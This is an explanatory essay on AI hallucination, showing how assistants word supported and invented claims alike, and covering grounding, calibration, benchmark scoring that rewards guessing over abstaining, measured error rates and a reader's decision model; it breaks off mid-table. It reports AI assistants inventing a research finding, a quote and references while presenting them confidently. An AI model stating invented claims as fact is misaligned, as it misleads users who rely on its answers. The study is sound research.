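# Supported and invented claims in one voice: how AI answers lose their reliability signal, and what can restore it

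## Grounded and ungrounded claims, trust and reliance

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in fluent prose. Each uses a large language model, a program that builds text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Many assistants also search the web or read documents the user supplies. Much of what they write is correct, but some of it is false and has no evidence behind it, which researchers usually call hallucination. Both kinds of statement can appear in the same answer, and the wording may do little to help readers decide which parts to use, look up or drop.

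*AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (Illingworth, 2026) describes what happened when Sam Illingworth asked Claude in April to summarise a paper he had written with Kirsten Jack. According to the summary, which also got the year wrong, the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper, *Rhyme and reason* (2018), is a qualitative study that did not examine memory and contains no 27% figure. It describes poetry workshops with people living with mental health needs in Manchester and with asylum seekers and refugees in Bristol. Illingworth and Jack interpreted the poems to learn what the participants knew and thought about environmental change.

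Illingworth says he caught the error only because the paper was his. The summary read well, it had "the confident tone of an abstract", and a figure like 27% makes a sentence seem checked. Another reader could have corrected the year from the paper's first page, but would have had to go through the whole paper to establish that the memory finding was not in it. This is one anecdote about a model that newer ones have since replaced, so it can't show how often assistants invent findings, but it is useful because the right answer is known. Illingworth reports that things are much better now in his own use, and that the usual problem is a summary that claims more than its source, which is real.

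### Claims, grounds and truth

A *claim* is the smallest statement in an answer that can be true or false by itself. A sentence is too coarse a unit because it can contain both true and false claims. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had three AI systems write short biographies and split the text into "atomic facts", each carrying one piece of information. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 atomic facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed facts that Wikipedia supported with facts that it did not. For example, the search-based assistant Perplexity wrote that Glover Teixeira became an American citizen on November 25th, 2023, but Wikipedia dates this to November 2020. He did become a citizen, but the date is wrong, so judging the whole sentence "right" or "wrong" would miss one of the two.

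A claim is *grounded* when evidence that the system had, or can point to, supports it. A retrieved document is the usual example. A claim with no such support is *ungrounded*. Whether the claim is true is a separate matter, because evidence can be bad and guesses can be lucky. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, recalls a case of bad evidence from February 2025, when Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above the search results, cited an April Fool's satire about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. The four combinations look like this:

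| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Grounded** | An assistant that has read Illingworth and Jack's paper places the workshops in Manchester and Bristol. | AI Overview presents the computer-powering bees as fact, with the satirical article as its source. |
| **Ungrounded** | An assistant that has seen only the paper's title guesses that some of the work took place in Manchester. | Claude's summary credits the paper with a 27% effect on memory. |

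An ungrounded claim that is false is an *invented claim*. "Hallucination" often means the same thing, but its meaning has changed over time. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces how the word first covered text without grounds in the input and later came to cover fluent text that is wrong about the world. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) try to reverse this change by defining hallucination as output inconsistent with the user's input or the model's training data, and factuality as correctness against an outside authority.

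Their examples use the Olympics. When asked for the latest Summer Games, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 answers Tokyo, 2021. That answer was false by December 2024, because Paris had since hosted the Games, but it is consistent with the model's training data. In the opposite case, a user supplies a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document. The model answers Paris, which is the real location but not the one the document gives.

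Different faults need different fixes. A model that declines to answer when it lacks information will invent less, as Bang and colleagues point out, but it will have no more information than before. Newer documents would correct the Tokyo answer but wouldn't help a model that fails to use the documents it is given.

If training data counts as evidence, the Tokyo answer is grounded, but readers cannot inspect the training data to check. Even Bang and colleagues have to assume that it includes Wikipedia when they build their tests. To a reader, a claim the model learned from many good sources can look exactly like one it made up, unless a source can be cited for the learned claim.

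Mixing up the two standards also spoils measurement. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, examine tests in which a program compares a model's answer with a short reference answer $R$ and labels it as hallucinated or not. They write $R \models c$ when the reference supports a claim $c$ and $R \models \neg c$ when it contradicts $c$. Two rules are then possible:

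- *Faithfulness*: the answer counts as hallucinated if it contains any claim $c$ with $R \not\models c$.
- *Factual correctness*: the answer counts as hallucinated if it contains any claim $c$ with $R \models \neg c$, or any specific, checkable claim that is false.

The rules agree on correct answers with nothing added, correct answers with a false detail added, and answers that contradict the reference. They differ when the model gives the correct answer and adds something true that the short reference omits. The faithfulness rule marks this as a hallucination because the added claim is not in the reference.

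To see how much this matters, Valjakka and colleagues collected 900 answers from three small open models and had a person label each one for factual correctness, using outside sources where the reference did not settle the matter. A second person independently labelled 300 of them and agreed well with the first (Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Automated labels matched the human ones much less closely. When the researchers told the language models acting as judges to apply the correctness rule instead of the faithfulness rule, agreement with the human labels improved for most pairings of judge and answering model, and wrongly flagged answers made up a smaller share of the errors. Some of the "hallucinations" in such tests are therefore true statements. Valjakka and colleagues do not object to the faithfulness rule itself, which is often the right one for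 a summary of a document. The 27% clearly fails under that rule.

Min and colleagues chose support over truth deliberately. Their score for an answer is the share of its atomic facts that a named source supports:

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

where $A_y$ is the list of atomic facts in answer $y$ and $C$ is the source, here Wikipedia. This makes the question answerable, at the price of inheriting the faults of $C$. When they went through 30 of Perplexity's claims that annotators had marked as unsupported, they put one down to Wikipedia contradicting itself and three to annotator error, typically because the supporting passage was on a page other than the subject's own.

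### Uniform presentation and reliability signals

Readers would have little trouble with either distinction if ungrounded claims looked different on the page. *Uniform presentation* means wording grounded and ungrounded claims alike, so that readers cannot tell them apart by tone, form or layout. It results from how developers build and train language models. Because of it, the 27% appears in the same declarative prose as a correct description of the workshops would.

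Whether a wrong answer counts as a hallucination can depend on how it is presented. In *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, annotators record a wrong answer as an error rather than a hallucination if the model states its uncertainty, because the model has not presented the information as fact. The content is just as wrong, but the stated uncertainty warns the reader.

Such a warning is useful only if it is more common on wrong claims than on correct ones. A *reliability signal* is any feature of an answer whose presence indicates that a claim is more or less likely to be correct. Suppose an answer contains 100 claims, 80 of them correct, and 20 of the 100 include the word "probably". If 12 of those 20 are correct, a claim with "probably" has a 60% chance of being right and a claim without it has an 85% chance (68 of 80), so the word is a signal. If 16 of the 20 were correct,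 both chances would be 80% and the word would not be a signal.

A signal can also exist unintentionally. In the biographies that Min and colleagues studied from three systems, facts late in the text were less often supported than facts near the beginning, for every system. A reader who knew this would have a weak reason to check the last lines first. Readers can also be impressed by a feature that isn't a signal, as with the 27%, whose precision carried no information about whether the claim was right.

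Designers who want to add a reliability signal mostly use one of two devices. A *confidence marker* is a word, number or visual sign that shows the reader how sure the system is of a claim. A citation points to a source, and its value depends on *citation support*, which is whether the source states or implies the claim it is cited for. A claim can have perfect citation support and still be false, as when AI Overview took a claim from the satire about bees.

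### Trust, checking and reliance

*Trust* is the attitude of expecting the system's answer to serve the user's purpose. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) adds that trust requires the user to see a risk of a bad outcome, and describes trust as the attempt to anticipate what the system will do despite that risk. On this account, someone who reads an AI summary for amusement, with nothing at stake, is not trusting it.

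*Reliance* is the behaviour of acting on an answer. A doctor who distrusts an assistant may still follow its suggestion because the clinic is full, and a user who thinks highly of an assistant may still ignore a particular answer. *Overreliance* is acting on answers that are wrong, and *underreliance* is rejecting answers that are right. An answer that mixes correct and invented claims can lead to both. If Illingworth had not known the paper and had repeated the whole summary in a lecture, he would have overrelied on the memory claim. A reader who finds that the 27% was invented and rejects the rest of the summary may underrely on claims that are correct.

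*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on how people use AI advice and separates two steps between trust and reliance. The paper defines *skepticism* as recognising that a response may be inaccurate or may need checking. *Verification* is checking the response against one or more other sources, though a person may check and still miss the error. *Reliance* is whether the response affects the decision. None of these guarantees the next. A user may suspect an answer and still act on it, or reject it on a hunch.

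Blanchard and colleagues also distinguish two ways in which suspicion can start. Something in the response may prompt it, such as an inconsistency or a clash with what the reader already knows. Or the reader may know that certain types of content, such as numbers or legal citations, tend to be wrong, and check them however good they look. Illingworth's discovery started in the first way, and it depended on knowledge that hardly anyone else has. According to the review, correct and hallucinated responses can be equally fluent and confident, so a reader without that knowledge may find nothing suspicious in the text. Illingworth now recommends asking for the original source of every number and then opening it, which does not depend on noticing anything odd.

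Researchers have mostly measured reliance, the last step in this chain. Of the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulate, nearly all measure reliance, while six examine verification and two examine skepticism. This limits how well the experiments on users can explain changes in reliance. If a warning label leads people to follow fewer wrong answers, they may have checked more, or they may have become warier of all answers and so rejected right ones too. One study in the review lowered people's general trust in AI as a source, but specific pieces of AI-generated misinformation still influenced them about as much as before.

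### Calibration and discrimination

Readers and the people who design confidence markers need to judge confidence by two properties, calibration and discrimination. *Calibration* is agreement between confidence and the share of claims that prove correct. *Discrimination*, which psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity, is the ability to give correct claims higher confidence than incorrect ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes both properties, and illustrates calibration with answers that are given with 80% confidence and are correct 80% of the time.

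Three readers judge the answer from the earlier example, which has 100 claims, 80 of them correct. Ann gives every claim an 80% chance of being correct. She is perfectly calibrated but has no idea which 20 claims are wrong. Ben sorts the claims into 75 that he thinks are solid, which he gives a 96% chance, and 25 that he thinks are doubtful, which he gives 32%. He is right about the chances, since 72 of the solid claims and 8 of the doubtful ones are correct. Cara sorts the claims the same way but is timid, and gives the two groups 60% and 50%.

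Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, describe standard measures of calibration and discrimination. Expected calibration error groups claims by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Discrimination is measured by the area under a curve (AUC), which equals the probability that a randomly drawn correct claim received higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one. Ties count as half, so chance performance is 0.5.

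| Reader | Confidence | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80% for all 100 claims | 0 points | 0.50 |
| Ben | 96% for 75 claims, 32% for 25 | 0 points | 0.875 |
| Cara | 60% for the same 75, 50% for the same 25 | 31.5 points | 0.875 |

If each of them has time to check 25 claims, Ann can only pick at random and should expect to find 5 errors. Ben and Cara both check claims from the doubtful group and find 17. Cara's numbers are badly off, but deciding what to check depends on the ranking, and hers is as good as Ben's.

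*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, published in March 2026, draws the same contrast for AI systems. According to the paper, poor calibration leads a user to misread a confidence score, while zero sensitivity makes the score "entirely uninformative". That is slightly too strong for Ann's case. Her 80% is uninformative about any particular claim, but it does help her decide whether one error in five is too many for her purpose, and so whether to use the assistant at all. Real systems tend to have imperfect calibration and sensitivity without failing completely at either. In results for the older model GPT-3.5 that Steyvers and Peters reproduce, the AUC was 0.778 and the model's confidence exceeded its accuracy.

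Jacovi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by analyzing trust. They imagine a model that is right only half the time on a yes-or-no task, no better than chance, but whose errors follow a pattern. Once users can see the pattern, they can trust the model on the cases where it does well, even though its overall accuracy has not changed. On this view, users can trust a model to be correct only if they have access to whatever distinguishes its correct answers from its incorrect ones. When supported and invented claims are presented in the same way, readers cannot get that information from the wording, and those who have no other source are in Ann's position at best.

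This is the best case, because Ann knows the 80% figure. Most readers do not, and may feel more or less sure than that. Jacovi and colleagues separate warranted from unwarranted trust, since a person can trust a system without being able to anticipate how it will behave. For mixed answers, we therefore need to ask both how much trust an answer warrants, given what its reader can see and knows about the system, and how much trust people actually give it. Evidence on one question does not settle the other.

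## Why models write supported and invented claims in the same voice

How much to trust an answer that mixes supported and invented claims depends partly on how the model produced it. Developers train a language model in two stages. During *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. During *post-training*, developers use example answers, ratings and test scores to adjust the resulting *base model* so that it responds helpfully. The model starts writing supported and invented claims in the same voice during pretraining, and the incentives in post-training do little to change that.

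### Learning the style and filling the gaps

Reference works, news reports and scientific papers mostly state things without hedging. A model trained on them learns the form of sentences like "She was born on 4 March" along with the birthdays in the text. The form appears constantly, but a particular person's birthday may appear once or never.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models rarely get spelling, grammar or politeness wrong because these follow patterns, whereas birthdays follow no pattern and a model can only memorise them. An assured tone is also a pattern, so a model can use the same tone for a birthday it has memorised and one it has invented. Three of the four researchers did the work at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. *Nature* published a revised version of the paper as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes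 hallucinations* (2026).

In one of their examples, they asked three assistants what "PGGB" stands for. A correct answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude named an investment fund and added that it trades on the New York Stock Exchange. A correct answer about a fund would contain that kind of detail.

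According to the theory, pretraining would lead to such errors even if every training text were true. Divide all plausible statements into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors. The training text follows a distribution $p$ that contains only valid statements, and the model has learned an approximation $\hat p$. Now use the model as a test of validity: a statement passes if $\hat p$ gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. Call the set of statements that pass $A$. Apply the test to a mixture, half drawn from $p$ and half drawn evenly from the errors. Its misclassification rate $m$ satisfies

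$$2m = p(V \setminus A) + \frac{|E \cap A|}{|E|}$$

The first term counts valid statements that fail and the second counts errors that pass. Each error that passes has a probability above $1/|E|$, so the second term is at most $\hat p(E \cap A)$, the model's chance of producing one of them. The first term is the training probability outside $A$, which differs from the model's probability outside $A$ by $\delta = |\hat p(A) - p(A)|$ at most. Valid statements can account for no more than $|V|/|E|$ of the model's probability there, and errors make up the rest. Adding the two terms gives a lower limit on how often the model produces errors:

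$$\hat p(E) \;\geq\; 2m - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

A model that cannot separate valid statements from errors must therefore produce errors, as long as the last two terms are small. For birthdays missing from the training text, $m$ is close to one half. The second term is small because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The third term measures miscalibration, which pretraining tends to make small.

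A related theorem implies that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

*Innovation* (2026) examines an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, in which a "fact" is anything the source documents can contain. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one, so the earlier version is about grounding rather than truth. Kalai and colleagues cover both by assuming that all training text is valid, since a false statement cannot be grounded in true text. Real training text contains errors, which they expect to make models err more often.

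Researchers disagree about whether this makes invented claims inevitable. Shao, in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, calls hallucinations "structurally inevitable" and expects them to persist as long as models work by predicting the next word. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says they are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. The theorem supports OpenAI, because it applies only to models whose probabilities match the training text. A program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions and says "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate, though it would be of little use.

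Models do decline to answer some questions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 350 short questions, including some about made-up artworks and research papers and some about real but obscure ones. The models declined more often when the item was made up and struggled more with the obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure paper leaves some trace in the training text, which gives a guess a chance of being right, while a made-up paper leaves none. If so, the riskiest questions are those on which the model has a little information.

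### Blending remembered and retrieved text

When an assistant uses search, it first retrieves web pages or documents and adds passages from them to the model's input. The model then predicts each word from that input and from what it learned in training. Ordinary prediction doesn't label words by source. If the passages lack a detail that the answer seems to need, the model may supply it from training, correctly or not, in the same sentence as details from the passages.

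The European Broadcasting Union and 22 public broadcasters tested how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answer questions about the news (*News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 2025). When the BBC asked Perplexity why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike, the answer included a section headed "Key Quotes". The first quote reworded what a union leader had said in a BBC article. The second, attributed to a council spokesperson, was not in the cited source, and the BBC could not find it anywhere else. Both were in quotation marks, with a speaker and a numbered source.

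In another case the EBU describes, Copilot named Francis as the current pope and then gave the date of his death. Copilot may have mixed older and newer text, although nobody established where each statement came from. The Finnish broadcaster Yle noticed that assistants often combined articles from different dates into one misleading account.

Errors already in the input can spread in the same way. LawZero, an organisation developing an alternative kind of AI, describes an experiment in which researchers at Mount Sinai inserted one fake condition or laboratory test into otherwise normal patient descriptions. Leading models built on the fake detail about two thirds of the time. A model's own mistakes can spread too, because its earlier answers become part of the input for later ones. Fan and colleagues found that between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared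 later in the conversation.

Models hold some information about their own reliability, which methods of estimating doubt are meant to extract, but by default it doesn't appear in their prose. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which a model's internal activity, and its replies to further questions, helped predict whether its answers were accurate. They also reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the base model was well calibrated but became less so after post-training. LawZero's claim that an AI "has no way of distinguishing its real answers from the ones it makes up" is therefore too strong.

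### Why guessing scores better than admitting ignorance

Post-training could teach models to express this uncertainty, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model has probability $q$ of guessing correctly, a guess scores $q$ points on average and abstaining scores zero, so guessing gives a higher average score whenever $q$ is above zero.

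Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both know the answers to the same 60 and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. Model A abstains on those 40 and scores 60. Model B guesses, gets about 10 right and 30 wrong, and scores about 70. B ranks higher even though it gave about 30 false answers and A gave none.

A penalty for errors changes the result. If each error costs $L$ points, the average score from guessing is $q - (1-q)L$, which is above zero only when $q > L/(1+L)$. Kalai and colleagues use four penalties, and the two models would score as follows:

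| Points lost per error | Guessing pays if the chance of being right exceeds | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60 | 70 |
| 1 | 50% | 60 | 40 |
| 3 | 75% | 60 | −20 |
| 9 | 90% | 60 | −200 |

(The 2025 paper prints the penalty for the 75% threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3, which is the figure in the *Nature* version.)

On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, yet o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed in 2025, nine gave no credit for abstaining. Likewise, a grader who marks answers only right or wrong gives no credit for leaving out a doubtful detail or expressing doubt about it.

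The *Nature* version adds an experiment with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had each model answer every SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also accuracy, so a developer judging by accuracy alone would have had reason to reject the method. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question and scored accordingly, the method scored higher than the ordinary answers at every penalty.

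The ordinary answers also show how far the models misjudged their chances of being right. All four abstained more when the question stated a higher penalty, but at penalties of 3 and 9 they all scored below zero and would have done better by answering "I don't know" every time. The experiment shows what each scoring rule rewards. It did not test whether developers respond to these rewards by building models that guess, though that is plausible.

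Human ratings may also discourage models from expressing uncertainty. Developers often train models on people's judgements of which of two answers is better, and Zhou and co-authors reported in 2024 that these judgements tend to count against answers that express uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues note that the grading guide for WildBench, the only one of the ten benchmarks that gives partial credit for abstaining, may likewise rank "I don't know" below a fair answer containing a hallucination. The stage of training that uses human judgements can remove familiar falsehoods, but it can also make a model less willing to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues cite mostly older research in which training on human feedback reduced some falsehoods, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Fan and colleagues, however, cite a 2025 warning by Song and others that reinforcement fine-tuning,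 which trains a model by rewarding its outputs, can make it less likely to refuse unanswerable questions.

### Splitting answers into claims

A short question usually has one right answer to grade against, but a long answer has to be graded differently. Most researchers now follow Min and colleagues' FActScore, which splits an answer into claims and calculates the share that Wikipedia supports.

A later system called SAFE searches Google instead. A language model writes a query for each claim, reads the results and repeats this up to five times before judging the claim. Fan and colleagues point out that SAFE uses only the short extracts on the results page. It may reject a true claim because the supporting passage is in a table or footnote elsewhere on the source page, or accept a false one because an extract is ambiguous.

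Their own system takes an answer that the model had to write with citations, extracts the claims and retrieves the full text of the sources, both web pages and PDFs. It then selects the most relevant passages, about 1,500 words at most, and judges whether the cited work exists as described and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either test counts as hallucinated.

In one claim that failed, a model wrote that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge". It cited the correct paper, but the paper requires questions whose answers do not change over time.

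To check the system, two postgraduate students spent about ten hours assessing just over 120 claims from ten answers. They agreed with each other in 92.5% of cases on whether the source supported the claim. The automated system agreed with their joint verdict in 87.9% of cases, and SAFE did so in 81.8%. Small differences between models in such tests therefore mean little.

Error rates also depend on whether a study counts claims or answers. If 1% of claims are wrong and errors occur independently, about 26% of answers containing 30 claims will have at least one error. AIgazine reports both kinds of figure from OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.2 Thinking, which used questions designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. An AI grader with web access found that 0.8% of claims were incorrect and 5.8% of responses had at least one major error.

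### Rates in long answers

OpenAI's figures are at the low end of current estimates, and HalluHard's are at the high end because Fan and colleagues chose questions that would remain difficult for models with search. The questions cover legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, in three-turn conversations. Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate across the four fields was 60.0% without web search and 30.2% with it. For GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning, the rates were 53.8% and 38.2%. Gemini 3 Pro, tested only without search, reached 61.9%. The averages mix two units, because for programming the researchers counted whole responses that contained an invented package, function or option.

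Search helped in some cases but not others. It cut Opus 4.5's rate on medical guidelines from 85.6% to 29.2%, but the model's rate on programming rose slightly, from 25.7% to 29.0%. GPT-5.2 did about equally well on legal cases with and without search. The effect of more reasoning also varied. On legal cases, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 28.8% at the lowest reasoning setting, then fluctuated at higher settings, while Opus 4.5's rate stayed at about 45% at every setting. Models that reason more tend to write longer answers with more references, which gives them more chances to make errors.

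Other results fall between these extremes. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives scores on a Google grounding benchmark, which tests whether an answer keeps to a document supplied with the question. GPT-5 scored 69.6%, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0% and Claude Opus 4.5 62.1%. LawZero cites a peer-reviewed Stanford study of legal research tools, in which 17% to 33% of answers were incorrect or unsupported.

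The questions in the broadcasters' study were more ordinary. The 30 core questions came from audiences and included "Is Türkiye in the EU?" and "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" In late May and early June 2025, each broadcaster put them to the free versions of the four assistants and asked them to use that broadcaster's reporting where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of fact from opinion, and whether the assistant had added opinions.

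They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers. These included missing sources, incorrectly described sources, and claims that the cited source did not support. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while no other assistant exceeded 24%. Rates of significant accuracy problems varied much less, from 18% to 22% across the assistants. Of the 1,053 answers that quoted someone directly, 12% had significant problems with the quotes.

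These are percentages of whole answers, so they can't be compared with the share of false claims in HalluHard. The judges also worked for organisations with an interest in how assistants use their journalism, and asking for a particular broadcaster's reporting may have made sourcing harder. Still, accuracy was similar across the four assistants, which suggests that the problem is not specific to one product.

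Several broadcasters also commented on the tone. The Georgian broadcaster GPB wrote that ChatGPT and Gemini in particular produced answers that read like polished news articles, which hid missing sources and made-up agreement. A BBC journalist criticised Gemini for giving an explanation when the accurate answer was that nobody knew.

### Fewer errors, but less obvious ones

Newer models usually make fewer errors on the same test. Without extended reasoning or search, GPT-5 had an error rate of 71.8% on HalluHard, and its successor GPT-5.2 had one of 58.8%. CCStartup's *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025) reports OpenAI's finding that 9.6% of GPT-5's claims were incorrect, compared with 12.9% for GPT-4o. But OpenAI figures reported by AIgazine show the rate for the reasoning models rising from 1.1% with GPT-5 to 1.5% with GPT-5.1, then falling to 0.8% with GPT-5.2.

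In the BBC's tests, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in the broadcasters' study. The share with accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be chance with 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second. ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve on accuracy. The BBC also used paid versions of some assistants in the first round and free ones in the second, so the comparison does not measure only progress in the models.

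Models still invent names of software packages about as often as they did in 2024. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five models on almost 40,000 responses each. The share of package names that did not exist ranged from 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini. In an earlier study, the best model, GPT-4 Turbo in 2024, had a rate of 3.59%. Some of the five are small, cheap models, and larger ones might do better.

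Unsupported claims have become less common on most of these tests, but they remain frequent on difficult questions. They may also be harder to notice. One reason is that assistants now decline fewer questions, and a refusal at least shows the reader that something is missing. In the broadcasters' study, refusals fell from 3% in the first BBC round to 0.5%. The EBU cites similar research by NewsGuard, which rates news sources, that found chatbots left 31% of questions unanswered in August 2024 and 0% in August 2025. NewsGuard considers this one cause of an increase in false answers about the news over the same period.

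The other reason is that search removes the errors that are easiest to find. A reader can often discover an invented reference by looking for it. To discover that a real paper doesn't support a claim, the reader has to open the paper and find the relevant passage. Fan and colleagues report the overall rate and the rate of faulty references for research questions, and subtracting one from the other gives the share of claims that cite a real work but misstate its content:

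| Model | Faulty reference | Real reference, unsupported content | All hallucinated claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, no search | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

For GPT-5.2, nearly all the improvement came from better references, and the share of claims with a real reference but unsupported content barely changed. Opus 4.5 reduced both kinds of error, but claims with a real reference and unsupported content rose from 54% to 76% of its hallucinated claims. This is possibly in part because many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they retrieved. A model that has only a paper's title and a short extract may fill in the findings itself. Fan and colleagues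 did not test whether readers notice such errors, but even their two postgraduates, who were looking for them, needed about five minutes per claim.

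## What a reader can infer when every claim sounds alike

Few readers will spend five minutes checking each claim, as Fan and colleagues' two postgraduates did. Most have to judge an answer from what they can see and what they already know. If the wording doesn't separate supported claims from invented ones, readers have no more reason to believe one claim than another, so their doubt about the invented claims spreads to the correct ones. Whether they should therefore reject the whole answer depends on how much an error would harm them, how much effort a check takes, and what else they know.

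### How doubt spreads

For simplicity, suppose that every grounded claim in an answer is true and every ungrounded claim is invented. Let $G$ mean that a claim is grounded, $I$ that it is invented, and $w$ that it has the usual assured wording. Bayes' rule, which shows how evidence should change a probability, gives the chance that a claim is grounded once the reader has seen how it is worded:

$$P(G \mid w) = \frac{P(w \mid G)\,P(G)}{P(w \mid G)\,P(G) + P(w \mid I)\,P(I)}$$

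Under uniform presentation, assured wording is as likely for an invented claim as for a grounded one, so $P(w \mid G) = P(w \mid I)$. The two terms cancel, and because $P(G)$ and $P(I)$ add up to 1, what remains is

$$P(G \mid w) = P(G)$$

A reader who has only the wording to go on must judge each claim by the *base rate*, the share of claims that are correct in answers of this kind. If the base rate is 80%, the reader can give every claim only the same 80% chance of being true, including the claim of a 27% effect on memory in Illingworth's summary.

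The same rule is easier to use with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is grounded with the chance that it is invented:

$$\frac{P(G \mid w)}{P(I \mid w)} = \frac{P(w \mid G)}{P(w \mid I)} \times \frac{P(G)}{P(I)}$$

The ratio $P(w \mid G)/P(w \mid I)$ is the *likelihood ratio* of the wording. Wording is a reliability signal only if this ratio differs from 1. In the earlier example, the word "probably" has a ratio of 0.375 (it appears in 12 of 80 correct claims and 8 of 20 wrong ones), which lowers the odds that a claim is correct from 4:1 to 1.5:1.

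By the same calculation, invented claims elsewhere in the answer lower the confidence a reader can have in a correct claim only to the base rate. At a base rate of 80%, most of the answer is still right, but the reader can't tell which part.

### A worked example

Suppose a reader preparing a briefing has an answer with 20 claims. The reader knows that 16 are grounded and true and 4 are invented, but not which are which. Using a true claim earns the reader 1 point, and using an invented one loses 9, because the reader will have to correct the briefing and explain the mistake. Checking a claim deducts 1 point and always shows whether it is true.

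If the reader accepts all 20 claims, they gain 16 points and lose 36, for a total of −20. If they check all 20 and use the 16 that pass, they gain 16 points and lose 20 points to checking, for a total of −4. If they reject the whole answer, they get 0, which is the best of the three totals even though four fifths of the answer is correct.

The reason is that each claim is a bet. Let $p$ be the probability that a claim is correct, $b$ the benefit of using a correct claim and $c$ the cost of using an invented one. Using the claim gains $pb - (1-p)c$ on average, which is above zero only when

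$$p > \frac{c}{b + c}$$

With $b = 1$ and $c = 9$, this *acceptance threshold* is 0.9. At a base rate of 0.8, accepting a claim loses 1 point on average ($0.8 - 0.2 \times 9$). All 20 claims have the same probability, so they all fall below the threshold, and the reader loses 16 good claims to avoid four bad ones. The formula has the same form as Kalai and colleagues' rule for when to guess.

Now suppose the assistant flags some of its claims as doubtful, marking three of the four invented claims and also two of the grounded ones. That leaves 15 unflagged claims, of which 14 are correct. A reader who uses only those 15 gains 14 points for the correct claims and loses 9 for the wrong one, for a total of 5.

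The flags work by splitting one group of claims into two with different probabilities of being correct. A claim without a flag has a 14/15 chance, about 93%, which is above the threshold. A flagged claim has a 2/5 chance, far below it. The reader recovers 14 of the 16 correct claims without checking anything, even though the flags missed one of the four invented claims.

Flags can carry information and still be useless to this reader. If they marked only two of the four invented claims, along with the same two grounded ones, 16 claims would remain and 14 of them would be correct. That is 87.5%, up from 80% but still below 90%. The reader would lose 4 points by using the unflagged claims, so rejecting everything would again be the best choice. Starting from odds of 4 to 1, this reader needs a likelihood ratio above 2.25 to pass odds of 9 to 1. The better flags give unflagged claims a ratio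 of 3.5, and the weaker ones give 1.75.

Easier checking would also make the answer worth using. Checking a claim is better than rejecting it when $pb$ is greater than the points deducted for the check. In the example, a check deducts as many points as a correct claim earns, so checking can never beat rejecting. If each check deducted half a point, the reader could verify all 20 claims and finish with 6 points, slightly more than by relying on the flags.

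### Stakes, knowledge and topic

The case for rejecting the whole answer depends heavily on the 9-point penalty. Someone who wants ideas for a novel, or search terms to try in a library catalogue, loses little from a bad one. If we change only the cost of using an invented claim, the totals look like this:

| Cost of using an invented claim | Acceptance threshold | Use all 20 claims | Use only the 15 unflagged claims |
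|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 12 | 13 |
| 4 | 80% | 0 | 10 |
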